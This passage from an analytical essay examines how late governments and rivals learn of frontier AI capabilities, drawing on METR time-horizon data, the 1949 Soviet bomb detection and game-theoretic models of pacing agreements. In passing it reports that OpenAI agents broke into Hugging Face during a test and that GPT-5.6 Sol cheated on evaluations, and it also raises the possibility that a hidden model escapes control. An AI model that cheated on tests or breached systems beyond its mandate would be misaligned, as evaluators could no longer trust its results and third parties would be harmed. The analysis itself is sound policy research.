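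h is the hardest number to estimate. UK AISI's comparisons give a rough figure for attackers who depend on models they can download, since leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models that were four to seven months old. A government that hears of a new hacking ability on release day might have about that much warning. It may have much less warning of attacks that use the developer's own model. If partners could misuse a model from their first day, the access that Executive Order 14409 allows would give officials at most 30 days. Hugging Face had no warning in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test.

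News can also shorten h. In the example, Birch needs 25 weeks after Alder's announcement to match the result. If Alder had announced on February 15 and Birch had still needed 25 weeks, the dangerous model would have come out on August 9. The public would have heard eight weeks sooner but still had only 25 weeks to prepare. A private briefing to water companies would have avoided this problem, as long as nobody leaked it.

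### The progress a lag hides

While an outsider waits for news, the developer keeps improving its models. If some measure of ability doubles every d months, a lag of l months hides a factor of

2^(l/d).

This is how many times greater the developer's current ability is than the one the outsider knows about.

| Lag | Doubling every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2 |
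| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 64 |

A three-month lag matters little when ability doubles once a year, because the model's real ability is then only about 1.2 times what the outsider knows about. When ability doubles every month, the same lag leaves the outsider planning for a model with an eighth of the real ability. To keep the gap at 1.2 times, the outsider would have to hear within one month if ability doubles about every four months, and within about a week if it doubles every month.

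An outsider who knows both the lag and the doubling time can estimate current ability by multiplying the last reported level by the growth expected during the lag. The estimate will be wrong if the doubling time changes without the outsider noticing. For example, if officials assume that ability doubles every four months when it doubles every two, then with a three-month lag they will multiply by 1.7 instead of 2.8.

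### How fast ability is doubling

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time of AI time horizons at 196 days for 2019 to 2025. It was 131 days for models released since 2023, with a 95% range of 107 to 161, and 89 days for those released since 2024. The newest figure for models released since 2023, from METR's data file as of October 6, is 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. At that rate, time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.6 during a three-month lag, compared with 1.4 at the slowest of METR's rates and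 2.0 at the fastest.

Epoch AI's index gives a similar estimate. Naam cites a rule of thumb that each five-point rise in the index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times in five. The index has recently risen 14 points a year, which implies one doubling every 130 days. The two estimates are not fully independent, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR tested.

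UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that the time horizon for hacking was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than that faster trend predicted. Someone correcting for a three-month lag would have multiplied the time horizon by 1.3 using the November estimate, instead of by 1.6 using the February one.

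These measurements arrive late too. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and publication can come much later. When Metavert checked in October, METR had not updated its page since May 8. That gap of 151 days is longer than one doubling time. METR also considers readings above 16 hours unreliable, and an early version of Mythos Preview had already scored about 17. The chart therefore can't show whether progress sped up over the summer.

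Naam, who doubts that benchmarks reflect real research, estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 to 41 times as long. The hidden factor depends only on how fast task length grows, so an error in the starting length would not change it. But Naam also finds that task length for OpenAI's agents grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, a lag hides less progress in real research than the benchmark suggests.

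### AI that speeds up AI research

On November 5, 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

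If growth in time horizons sped up in proportion to growth in the benchmark index, starting from a doubling every 129 days, a three-month lag would hide a 2.7-fold increase (range 1.9 to 4.3) instead of a 1.6-fold one. This is only an illustration, because METR's 129-day estimate already includes some models from the faster period, and time horizons may not speed up in proportion to the index.

METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research work, with significant uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If better models are speeding up work on the next ones, the doubling time could keep shrinking, whereas growth driven by spending would slow when spending slowed. METR saw no significant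 bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more data.

Outsiders had little chance of measuring the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of released models alone could look like one jump at Mythos on an otherwise steady trend. With internal models included, the data showed progress at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

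The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR described by codename. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Readers of METR's report therefore learned of Model 2 between 14 and 18 weeks after its training ended, when Anthropic had already trained Models 3 and 4.

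Other evidence supports a speed-up in AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of four measures, and a trend two to three times as steep for reasoning models as for others. Several curves fitted the data well, so Epoch could not settle on one growth rate.

### The Soviet test of 1949

Governments have dealt with hidden progress before. In the late 1940s the United States wanted to know when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, and the Soviet government wanted to keep it secret. Burr (2009) traces the discovery through declassified documents. The September 9 entry comes from a CIA report featured in Foreign Policy's Document of the Week series.

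| Date (1949) | Event | Days since the test |
|---|---|---|
| August 29 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb in Kazakhstan | 0 |
| September 3 | A US Air Force plane flying from Japan to Alaska picks up radioactive traces | 5 |
| September 9 | The CIA director reports "abnormal radio-active contamination" to President Truman | 11 |
| September 19 | The Air Force's detection office reports on the alert | 21 |
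| September 20 | CIA analysts repeat that the first Soviet bomb will most probably come in mid-1953 | 22 |
| September 22 | The Air Force chief of staff tells the defense secretary he believes a bomb exploded | 24 |
| September 23 | Truman tells the public | 25 |

The lag was short compared with h. The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951, so the United States had more than two years between the detection and a serious threat. Planning its response in NSC 68, the April 1950 report that called for massive military spending, took seven months of that time, eight times as long as finding out about the bomb.

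The United States was far better at detecting the first Soviet atomic test than at forecasting it. Analysts had put the most probable date almost four years too late, although they allowed that mid-1950 was possible. Truman said in his announcement (Truman Library, 1949) that the government had always taken the probability of a foreign bomb into account. American officials heard within days because some had insisted on a detection system despite the reassuring forecasts. The Army gave the Air Force responsibility for detection in September 1947, but an interim network was operating routinely only by the spring of 1949, so a Soviet test in 1948 might have gone unnoticed.

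Sharing the news produced more evidence. Washington warned Britain that radioactive air would pass north of Scotland, and the British sent up special flights that collected more samples. Their next routine flight was not until September 14 and could have missed the radioactive air.

### Deadlines for nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, sets explicit limits on how long it should take to detect a diversion. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time a country would need to turn diverted material into parts for a bomb. The IAEA estimates conversion time cautiously, assuming that the country already has every facility it needs, has tested its processes, and has built and tested the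 bomb's non-nuclear parts.

The resulting goals are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and one year for natural and low-enriched uranium. The IAEA may accept longer times where it has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear material.

If detection takes as long as conversion, l equals h in the formula and there is no warning time. The IAEA estimates that converting plutonium already in metal form takes only seven to ten days, so an inspector who needed the whole month would be about three weeks late. The goals are still useful because they may deter a country that expects to be caught.

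A similar goal for AI would assume an attacker who has everything except the model, and require l to be no more than h − r. However, h is hard to estimate. Physicists can work out how long it takes to shape plutonium, but nobody has an equivalent table for AI, where rivals have taken anywhere from weeks to many months to catch up.

The comparison with nuclear practice fails because an AI test releases no physical evidence that other countries can collect. Wind carried debris from the Soviet explosion across borders. Without Soviet help, American scientists could tell from the debris that the bomb had used plutonium and could date the test to within about three days. Alder's water-plant test ran on computers inside the company and left a file with the results, so an aircraft would have had nothing to collect. The first trace outside the company would probably be an entry in a victim's computer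 logs, after h had already passed.

Inspectors also rely on counting, because plutonium that a country diverts goes missing from its store. Counting would not reveal that someone had copied a model's parameters, because the original stays in place.

### Hearing and believing

If officials hear the news but take b weeks to be convinced, warning time shrinks further, to h − l − b. In 1949, the Air Force collected the first sample five days after the Soviet atomic test, but needed another 16 to 19 days to be sure what it meant.

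The CIA's estimating office took longer still. Its analysts repeated the mid-1953 date a day after the detection office had reported on the alert. They had also not considered what the CIA's own agents had learned about the production of a metal used in making uranium. Burr blames the office's preoccupation with Soviet intentions, which had left it out of touch with scientific intelligence. The case shows how information can reach a government without reaching the people who write its forecasts.

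AI companies' warnings are easy to discount because the companies gain from appearing to have powerful technology. Anthropic's staff had been describing rapid acceleration for months, yet METR's team did not expect to find much, according to Mowshowitz. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that outside observers and policymakers cannot easily judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the companies (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the post).

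METR's report ought to be more convincing, since METR takes no payment from the companies. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version of the roughly 100-page report. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. An official who doubts the conclusion therefore has to decide whether to trust METR, and may well wait for more evidence.

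### False alarms

The September 1949 alert was the 112th from the American detection system. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. Going by that record, a commander would have estimated about a 1% chance that a new alert was real.

Whether to act on such odds depends on the cost. If responding costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worthwhile when the probability p that the alarm is real satisfies

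p > C ÷ L.

At a probability of 1%, a response has to cost less than a hundredth of the loss it would prevent. Sending up more aircraft easily met that condition, but rearming the country because of one filter would not have. The Air Force began with inexpensive checks and brought in laboratories and the British as the evidence grew. Each check raised the probability and so justified a more expensive step.

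Some claims about AI are false alarms too, such as the research contributions that Anthropic's staff wrongly credited to Mythos Preview. According to Metavert, METR judged at least 16% of runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Officials who have investigated a few false claims will probably be slower to believe the next one. A government that copied the Air Force could ask the developer for a demonstration or have its own testers repeat the result before telling anyone to spend money.

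*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines the US government's ability to detect and respond to AI threats. It draws on counterterrorism, pandemic planning and cybersecurity, where officials also watch for threats of uncertain likelihood. It suggests teaching national security staff about possible AI scenarios or appointing advisers who can brief them quickly, and writing response plans for particular threats. Training would shorten b and planning would shorten r, and a government can do both before any result exists. The paper leaves to future research the harder question of what information the government would need to detect an urgent threat reliably.

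### Warnings too vague to act on

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published a report on June 26, the day OpenAI announced the model. But the result was almost unusable because the model had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its standard setup. According to R&D World, METR estimated the 50% time horizon at about 11.3 hours under its usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. The estimate rose to 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, when METR discarded the cheating runs, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

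The highest estimate is 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every 129 days, that is more than 19 months of progress, far longer than any deployment lag outsiders have been able to date. The lowest estimate put the model slightly behind Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old, and the highest put it far ahead of everything METR had measured. METR did not consider any of the estimates robust, so even an official who read the report on the day it came out would not have known what the model could do.

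A warning can be vague about the danger and still be useful if it is specific about the response. The NSA's December 2 warning did not name any weak encryption method, but network operators could start acting on it the same day. In the invented example, Alder's home government could tell water companies in February to take their plants off the internet by October without mentioning Alder or its model. The companies would have enough time if they were willing to spend the money without being told why.

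## How hidden progress affects an agreement to slow down

Governments need early news of a new ability so they can prepare for it. Companies or countries that have agreed to slow down need it to check that the others are keeping their word. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and asks what makes coordination so hard.

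The two economists have modeled the problem twice, first in *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), where a firm finds out late that its rival has stopped, and then in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September), where it finds out late that its rival has sped up.

### A rival that speeds up unseen

In the September paper, Fudenberg and Koh start with two firms of equal capability. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a steady speed slower than racing. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, permanently ending both firms' profits. Pacing means developing exactly as fast as safety research advances.

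| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂ | Capability of the firm and of its rival | Equal at the start |
| g | Speed of safety research, as a share of racing speed | 0.5 |
| α | How strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit | 2 |
| β | How strongly its rival's capability lowers its profit | 1 |
| r | Discount rate, or how quickly future profit loses value | 3 |
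| λ | Hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes above the safe level | Several values |
| L | Lag before a firm's progress becomes visible | Several values |

A firm earns profit at the rate e^(αA₁ − βA₂). If both firms pace, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) and they face no risk. The value of pacing forever, as a multiple of current profit, is

P(0) = 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β)).

The 0 means that capability is zero distance above the safe level.

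Suppose one firm breaks the agreement and races. Its rival sees only what the cheater had achieved L earlier, so it keeps pacing for a time L. Meanwhile, the cheater's capability grows by L and the rival's by gL, so the cheater leads by L(1 − g). When the rival notices, it starts racing too, but neither firm can go faster than 1, so the lead never closes. If Alder and Birch had agreed to pace at half speed and Alder raced through its 13-week deployment lag, Alder would permanently be 6.5 weeks of full-speed work ahead of Birch.

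The cheater's payoff has one part for each period:

B(L) = ∫(0 to L) e^(−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) × ∫(L to ∞) e^(−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)) ds.

s is the time since the cheater began to race, and Λ(s) is the hazard that has built up by then, so e^(−Λ(s)) is the chance that no disaster has happened yet. The first integral covers the time when the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the time when both race. The factor in front of the second integral is the extra profit from the permanent lead.

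Income and risk also start only at release, whether or not the firm cheats, so the release date does not affect the comparison. The only date that affects B(L) is when the rival finds out. An earlier report from an embedded evaluator would shorten L without changing the release date.

### Three levels of danger

Proposition 4 of the paper states when an agreement to pace can hold. The hazard may rise as capability goes further past the safe level, so the paper summarizes it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing as valuable as it is under the varying one.

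| Effective hazard | Can pacing last? |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | No, however short the lag |
| At least (1 − g)(α − β), if the hazard always stays below (1 − g)α | Only if L is no longer than L*, the lag at which B(L*) = P(0) |
| At least (1 − g)α | Yes, however long the lag |

Detection matters only when the hazard is between the two cutoffs. The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing, after the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. Below this cutoff, both firms prefer racing, so there is nothing to agree on. The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, the extra profit growth a firm gets when it races alone. Above it, cheating loses money even if nobody notices.

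In that middle range, each firm paces until it sees cheating, then races forever. The threat is believable because a firm that sees cheating does best by racing. But joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag and every level of danger. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up profit without making anyone safer, because the danger depends on the more advanced firm. Proposition 4 therefore shows when pacing can last, but firms that expect each other to race will race even then.

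The proposition also doesn't settle the case where the effective hazard is moderate but the hazard eventually rises past the upper cutoff, which may be the most realistic case. Pacing still requires B(L) to be no greater than P(0) in that case, but the paper doesn't prove that this condition is sufficient.

### How long a lag an agreement can survive

With the values in the first table, P(0) is 1 ÷ (3 − 0.5) = 0.4. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the safe level, the formula for B(L) shortens to

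B(L) = 1/k − 0.5e^(−kL) ÷ (k(k + 0.5)), where k = 1.5 + λ.

Setting this equal to 0.4 gives the longest lag that still sustains pacing:

L* = −ln(2(k + 0.5)(1 − 0.4k)) ÷ k.

For a hazard of 0.8, k is 2.3 and the expression inside the logarithm is 2 × 2.8 × 0.08 = 0.448. The negative logarithm of 0.448 is 0.803, and dividing that by 2.3 gives 0.35.

| Hazard λ | Value of cheating if the rival notices at once | Value of cheating if it never notices | Longest lag that sustains pacing | Cheater's lead at that lag |
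|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.526 | None | – |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | No limit | – |

Greater danger makes a longer lag tolerable because it lowers the payoff from cheating but not from pacing. Firms that pace never go above the safe level, so pacing is worth 0.4 at any hazard. A cheater faces the hazard from the start and profits from its lead only as long as no disaster happens. In a more dangerous race, it needs a larger lead to make up for the risk, so it has to hide for longer. Raising the hazard by a third, from 0.6 to 0.8, makes the tolerable lag four times as long.

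The speed of safety research, g, matters even more. At a hazard of 0.8, the longest tolerable lag is 0.025 when g is 0.25, and there is no limit when g is 0.6. Faster safety research lets pacing firms earn more and leaves a cheater less extra progress to gain. Nobody has a reliable way to measure g, so two companies could honestly disagree about whether their agreement can survive the delays they face.

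These numbers are only illustrative and don't translate easily into months. If one unit of time is a year, the three lags are about one, four and seven months, within the range of the few deployment lags that outsiders have been able to date. But a discount rate of 3 would then mean that a firm values a dollar received in a year at five cents. If firms discount at a more ordinary 10% a year, one unit is 30 years, and the lags are about 3, 10 and 18 years. The other rates would shrink too, so profits under pacing would grow by less than 2% a year, which is implausibly slow for AI companies.

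### A rival that stops unseen

In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms develop at full speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. Danger comes only from development, so it ends when both have stopped. Each firm still has to find out whether the other has stopped, because a firm that has stopped can go on selling its old models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 about eight weeks apart, so a rival might need at least that long to notice that no new model was coming.

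In the model, news that a rival has stopped racing arrives after a random delay, at a constant rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. The news is never false, but a lack of news could mean either that the rival is still racing or that it has stopped and the news hasn't arrived yet.

If news is instant, development never goes beyond τᴿ, the first moment at which a firm would rather stop than continue even if its rival's technology were frozen. A firm that stops at τᴿ knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If news is slow, the firm that stops first loses profits while it waits for its rival to stop, because the rival keeps improving. The rival's work could also still cause the disaster.

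Proposition 7 covers the case where news arrives at a rate ω below a threshold ω̄. A firm then never gains by stopping first against a rival that races until it hears of the stop. There is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops, and in that equilibrium disaster is certain. Equilibria in which both firms stop can also exist.

The paper's example uses r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. Each value below is a multiple of current profit:

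- racing forever is worth 1 ÷ (r + λ − α + β), or 1.18;
- stopping beside a rival that never notices is worth 1 ÷ (r + λ + β), or 0.74;
- both firms stopping at once is worth 1 ÷ r, or 10.

The threshold is ω̄ = rα ÷ (λ − α + β) = 1/15, which corresponds to an average delay of 15 units of time. That is surprisingly long, because at a hazard of 1, disaster comes after an average of 1 unit if the race continues. At the threshold, the rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of noticing the stop before a disaster. The gamble still breaks even because a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as a race. At a lower hazard of 0.6, the longest tolerable average delay falls to 7, so here too greater danger makes a longer delay tolerable.

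The example overstates how easily cooperation can be sustained. Its values violate the paper's requirement that r be greater than α − β in this version of the model. Raising r to 0.3 meets the requirement and cuts the threshold delay from 15 to 5.

Proposition 8 covers fast news. Each firm would now like the other to stop first, since the one that stops second gets a slightly better product and already knows that its rival has stopped. But this advantage is only as large as the progress it can make before the news arrives, while every extra moment of joint racing is costly. Firms therefore don't hold out for long. If ω is above a second threshold, ω^cap, the average distance by which development overshoots τᴿ is at most

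1/ω + eM ÷ (c(ω − ω^cap)), with ω^cap = eM(r + M) ÷ c.

Here e is Euler's number, about 2.718. M is the highest combined rate at which danger and a rival's progress can reduce a firm's prospects, and c is the lowest rate at which the rival's progress alone reduces them. In the example M is 1.25 and c is 0.25, so ω^cap is about 18.3 and the bound applies only when the average delay is below 0.055. With an average delay of 0.02, firms could still overshoot by up to 0.45, with up to a 36% chance of disaster. With an average delay of 0.005, the overshoot is at most 0.08 and the chance of disaster at most about 8%. These are worst cases across all equilibria, and the typical overshoot may be much smaller.

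### Trust, and why faster news can backfire

The last part of *Racing to Ruin* drops the assumption that each firm knows its rival would stop if it had good reason to. Instead, each firm thinks there is a probability p that its rival is rational in this sense, and otherwise that it will never stop. The model expresses trust as the odds ℓ = p ÷ (1 − p).

Stopping beside a rival that never stops costs 1.18 − 0.74 = 0.44 compared with racing. Firms can risk this loss in two ways.

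Two rival firms can agree to stop on the same date, but each is then tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. If its rival is rational, a firm that waits for proof gets a payoff of (r + ω) ÷ (r(ω + r + λ − α)), compared with 10 for stopping on the agreed date. Stopping on that date is better only if the odds that the rival is rational, multiplied by the difference between these payoffs, come to at least 0.44.

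Alternatively, one firm can stop without an agreed date and hope the other follows. This is worthwhile only if the odds that the other follows, multiplied by the gain if it does, come to at least 0.44.

When news travels faster, a firm gains more if its rival follows it in stopping, but it also loses less by waiting for proof, which weakens its reason to stop on the agreed date. The table shows both effects at odds of 0.09, meaning that each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. At those odds, a loss or gain has to reach 4.84 to justify stopping.

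| Average delay | Loss from waiting for proof | Gain from being followed | What rational firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.88 | 1.01 | Both stop at once, or neither ever stops |
| 2 | 4.55 | 2.07 | Neither ever stops |
| 1 | 3.13 | 3.50 | Neither ever stops |
| 0.25 | 1.09 | 6.49 | One can stop first; both race forever with a probability of at most 56% |

When the average delay is 4, the firms can keep to an agreed date for stopping because waiting for proof would take too long. When the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, each firm prefers to wait for proof, so neither stops and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below about 0.56, cooperation becomes possible again because a firm that stops first can expect a quick response.

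In the example, this effect appears only when each firm gives its rival between a 7% and a 12% chance of being rational. Above 12%, shortening the delay never removes every way of stopping. Below about 5%, no speed of detection is enough, because a firm that stops is almost certainly stopping alone. These limits depend on r, λ, α and β, so the percentages are no guide to real companies.

### Relaxing the assumptions

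Both models have only two firms, but CAISI alone has testing agreements with five American developers, and several strong Chinese companies compete with them. When everyone sees a stop at once, the argument for stopping at τᴿ still works with more firms, since each one that stops leads the next to stop. Delay makes this harder because, if news reaches two rivals independently, the average wait until both have heard is 1.5 times as long as for one. Each firm also has to trust more rivals. If a firm gives each rival a 50% chance of being rational, the chance that all of them are is 25% with two rivals and about 6% with four.

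Other models also find that additional firms make racing worse. In the calibration of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the period of fastest AI progress lasts 18 months when three laboratories race and 69 months under a common rule. If only one laboratory restrains itself, the industry gets only part of the safety benefit. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that when the same resources are split among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed. If the market is large enough, firms in that model may race even when they expect winning to leave them worse off.

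In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the firms know how high the hazard is, but real companies disagree about it. With the September model's example values, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.4 will race whatever its rival does, while one that puts it at 0.8 is willing to pace. An agreement between them would fail even though they face the same danger. Secrecy can cause this kind of disagreement. If a developer finds an alarming ability in an unreleased model and tells nobody, its rival keeps underestimating the danger. News of a dangerous result can therefore help an agreement both by exposing progress and by raising the rival's estimate of the hazard.

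The September model uses a fixed lag, but real lags vary from one AI model to the next. This variation helps pacing survive because each extra week of hiding adds less to a cheater's payoff than the week before, so a cheater loses more from being caught early than it gains from being caught late. With a hazard of 0.8, pacing survives a fixed lag of 0.35. If the news arrived at random, as it does in *Racing to Ruin*, pacing would survive an average lag of 0.54.

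A company can also lengthen its own lag by holding a model back. In the September paper, a firm can neither earn income from a model nor use it for other work until release, so hiding it for longer would delay the income. In reality, staff use unreleased models to build the next ones. If a hidden model doubled the cheater's top speed, the lead would be L(2 − g) instead of L(1 − g), which is three times as long at g = 0.5. A hidden model can also be dangerous before release, for example if someone steals it or it escapes control. That would make cheating less attractive, since the risk would begin before the income.

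Finally, both models assume that a disaster would hurt everyone equally. A firm that expected to escape the worst effects would have less reason to hold back. *Racing to Ruin* also assumes that the danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if the danger persisted, firms would respond only to how fast the risk was growing, so a severe but constant danger would not stop a race. A higher background danger could prolong the race, because firms would have less left to lose.

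### Agreements between states

Both papers suggest that their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. Some writers on that competition distinguish a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing even if it is sure that the other has stopped, from a trust dilemma, in which each side races only because it fears that the other will. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) cites several authors who argue that AI is a trust dilemma, and presents a model in which the drawbacks of winning can outweigh the benefits. The September model implies that the information lag can determine which dilemma the two sides face. Between the two cutoffs, both sides prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing. If the lag is shorter than L*, each will pace as long as it expects the other to. If the lag is longer, each does better by cheating even if the other keeps pacing,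 so the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma even though their interests have not changed.

In a trust dilemma, the belief that a rival is racing can cause a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and groups associated with the United States. The paper warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if that story takes hold. In *Racing to Ruin*, low trust has the same effect.

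A state may also be able to hide its progress for much longer than a company. In the September model, a company has to release an AI model to earn money from it, and the release reveals its progress. A military or intelligence agency can benefit from a model it never reveals. For example, a government that found a weakness in its rival's encryption would gain the most by keeping it secret. For such a program, L has no upper limit, so pacing would last only if the danger were high enough to deter cheating by itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists covert state-backed programs in member countries among the main ways its proposed treaty could fail.

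Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, with the follower six months behind the leader. Suppose the follower secretly resumes development. The leader then has to detect this and restart its own program before the follower catches up:

detection delay + restart delay < catch-up time.

At the start of the pause, the catch-up time is 12 months, twice the six-month lead. In Gan's calibration, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less left to copy as it closes in on a leader that has paused. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program runs faster the later it starts. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months for a program that starts one year into the pause and 5.7 months for one that starts after two years. If the leader needs ten months to detect a secret program,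 it would detect one started at the beginning of the pause before the follower caught up, but not one started a year later, even though its visible lead hasn't changed.

Detection can deter cheating without being certain. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and successful cheating 3.2. A 32% chance of discovery in time is enough to bring the expected value of cheating down to 2.5. If a secret program must be found within 12 months, monitoring provides that chance when it would take 31 months on average to find one. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

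As the window shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive, until it costs more than cooperation is worth. In the example this happens after 18.9 months, or after 14.8 months with a one-month restart delay and 10.9 months with a two-month delay. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the results show how sensitive an agreement is to these inputs and do not predict how long a real one would last.

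Closely matched rivals have less time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If two countries have equal capability, a secret program puts the cheater ahead at once, so an agreement can work only if the cheater needs a long lead to gain a decisive advantage. If the required lead is 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, but if it is six months, cooperation never begins. Most published estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones. Gan's results depend heavily on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which is unknown.

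In Gan's model, greater danger also doesn't always help cooperation. When Gan replaces the example's mild risks with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, because two racing countries are more dangerous than one. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it, and no amount of monitoring helps. After 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, a race is survivable enough for the threat to work, and cooperation is possible until month 10.4. If a race instead carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat works from the first day, but cooperation is worth so little that it lasts only until month 0.1.

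The two approaches disagree because they make different assumptions about what a cheater gains. In the September model, a cheater gains only higher profits, so enough danger makes cheating unattractive even if the other side threatens nothing. Gan assumes that a successful cheater gains lasting strategic control and considers it worth the risk, so preventing cheating requires the other side to be willing to respond. Gan's assumption seems closer to how rival governments think, and under it early detection is useful only to a government that would act on what it found.

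Governments could also begin with less than a pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and working up to a full agreement, as past arms control has done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers verification necessary even for a mild slowdown, such as a limit on the size of new training runs. If two governments trusted each other as little as the firms in the 8% example, a first stage that cut the average delay from 4 to 2 would leave them unable to stop at all. They would have to cut the delay to about 0.5 before the added transparency helped.

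## Proposals for shortening the delay, and their costs

Outside evaluators who work inside a developer can learn of a result on the day testers find it. Anthropic began admitting evaluators on roughly these terms in October 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring every frontier developer to do so. Other proposals would require developers to report on unreleased models, delay the use of a new model in AI research by a few months, or leave rival states to monitor each other. Each would sacrifice some secrecy, money or time, and some could make a race more dangerous.

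### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in a September 12, 2026 essay as the first of three steps toward slower development. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he expects voluntary standards to work better if permanent evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. In the Fudenberg and Koh models, such an evaluator shortens the time a cheater can hide.

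Anthropic has since signed up several evaluators on different terms, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, an October 15 Reuters report carried by CNA.

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More information | Anything, subject to redactions they can dispute in public |
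| 3 (METR) | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as tier 2 |

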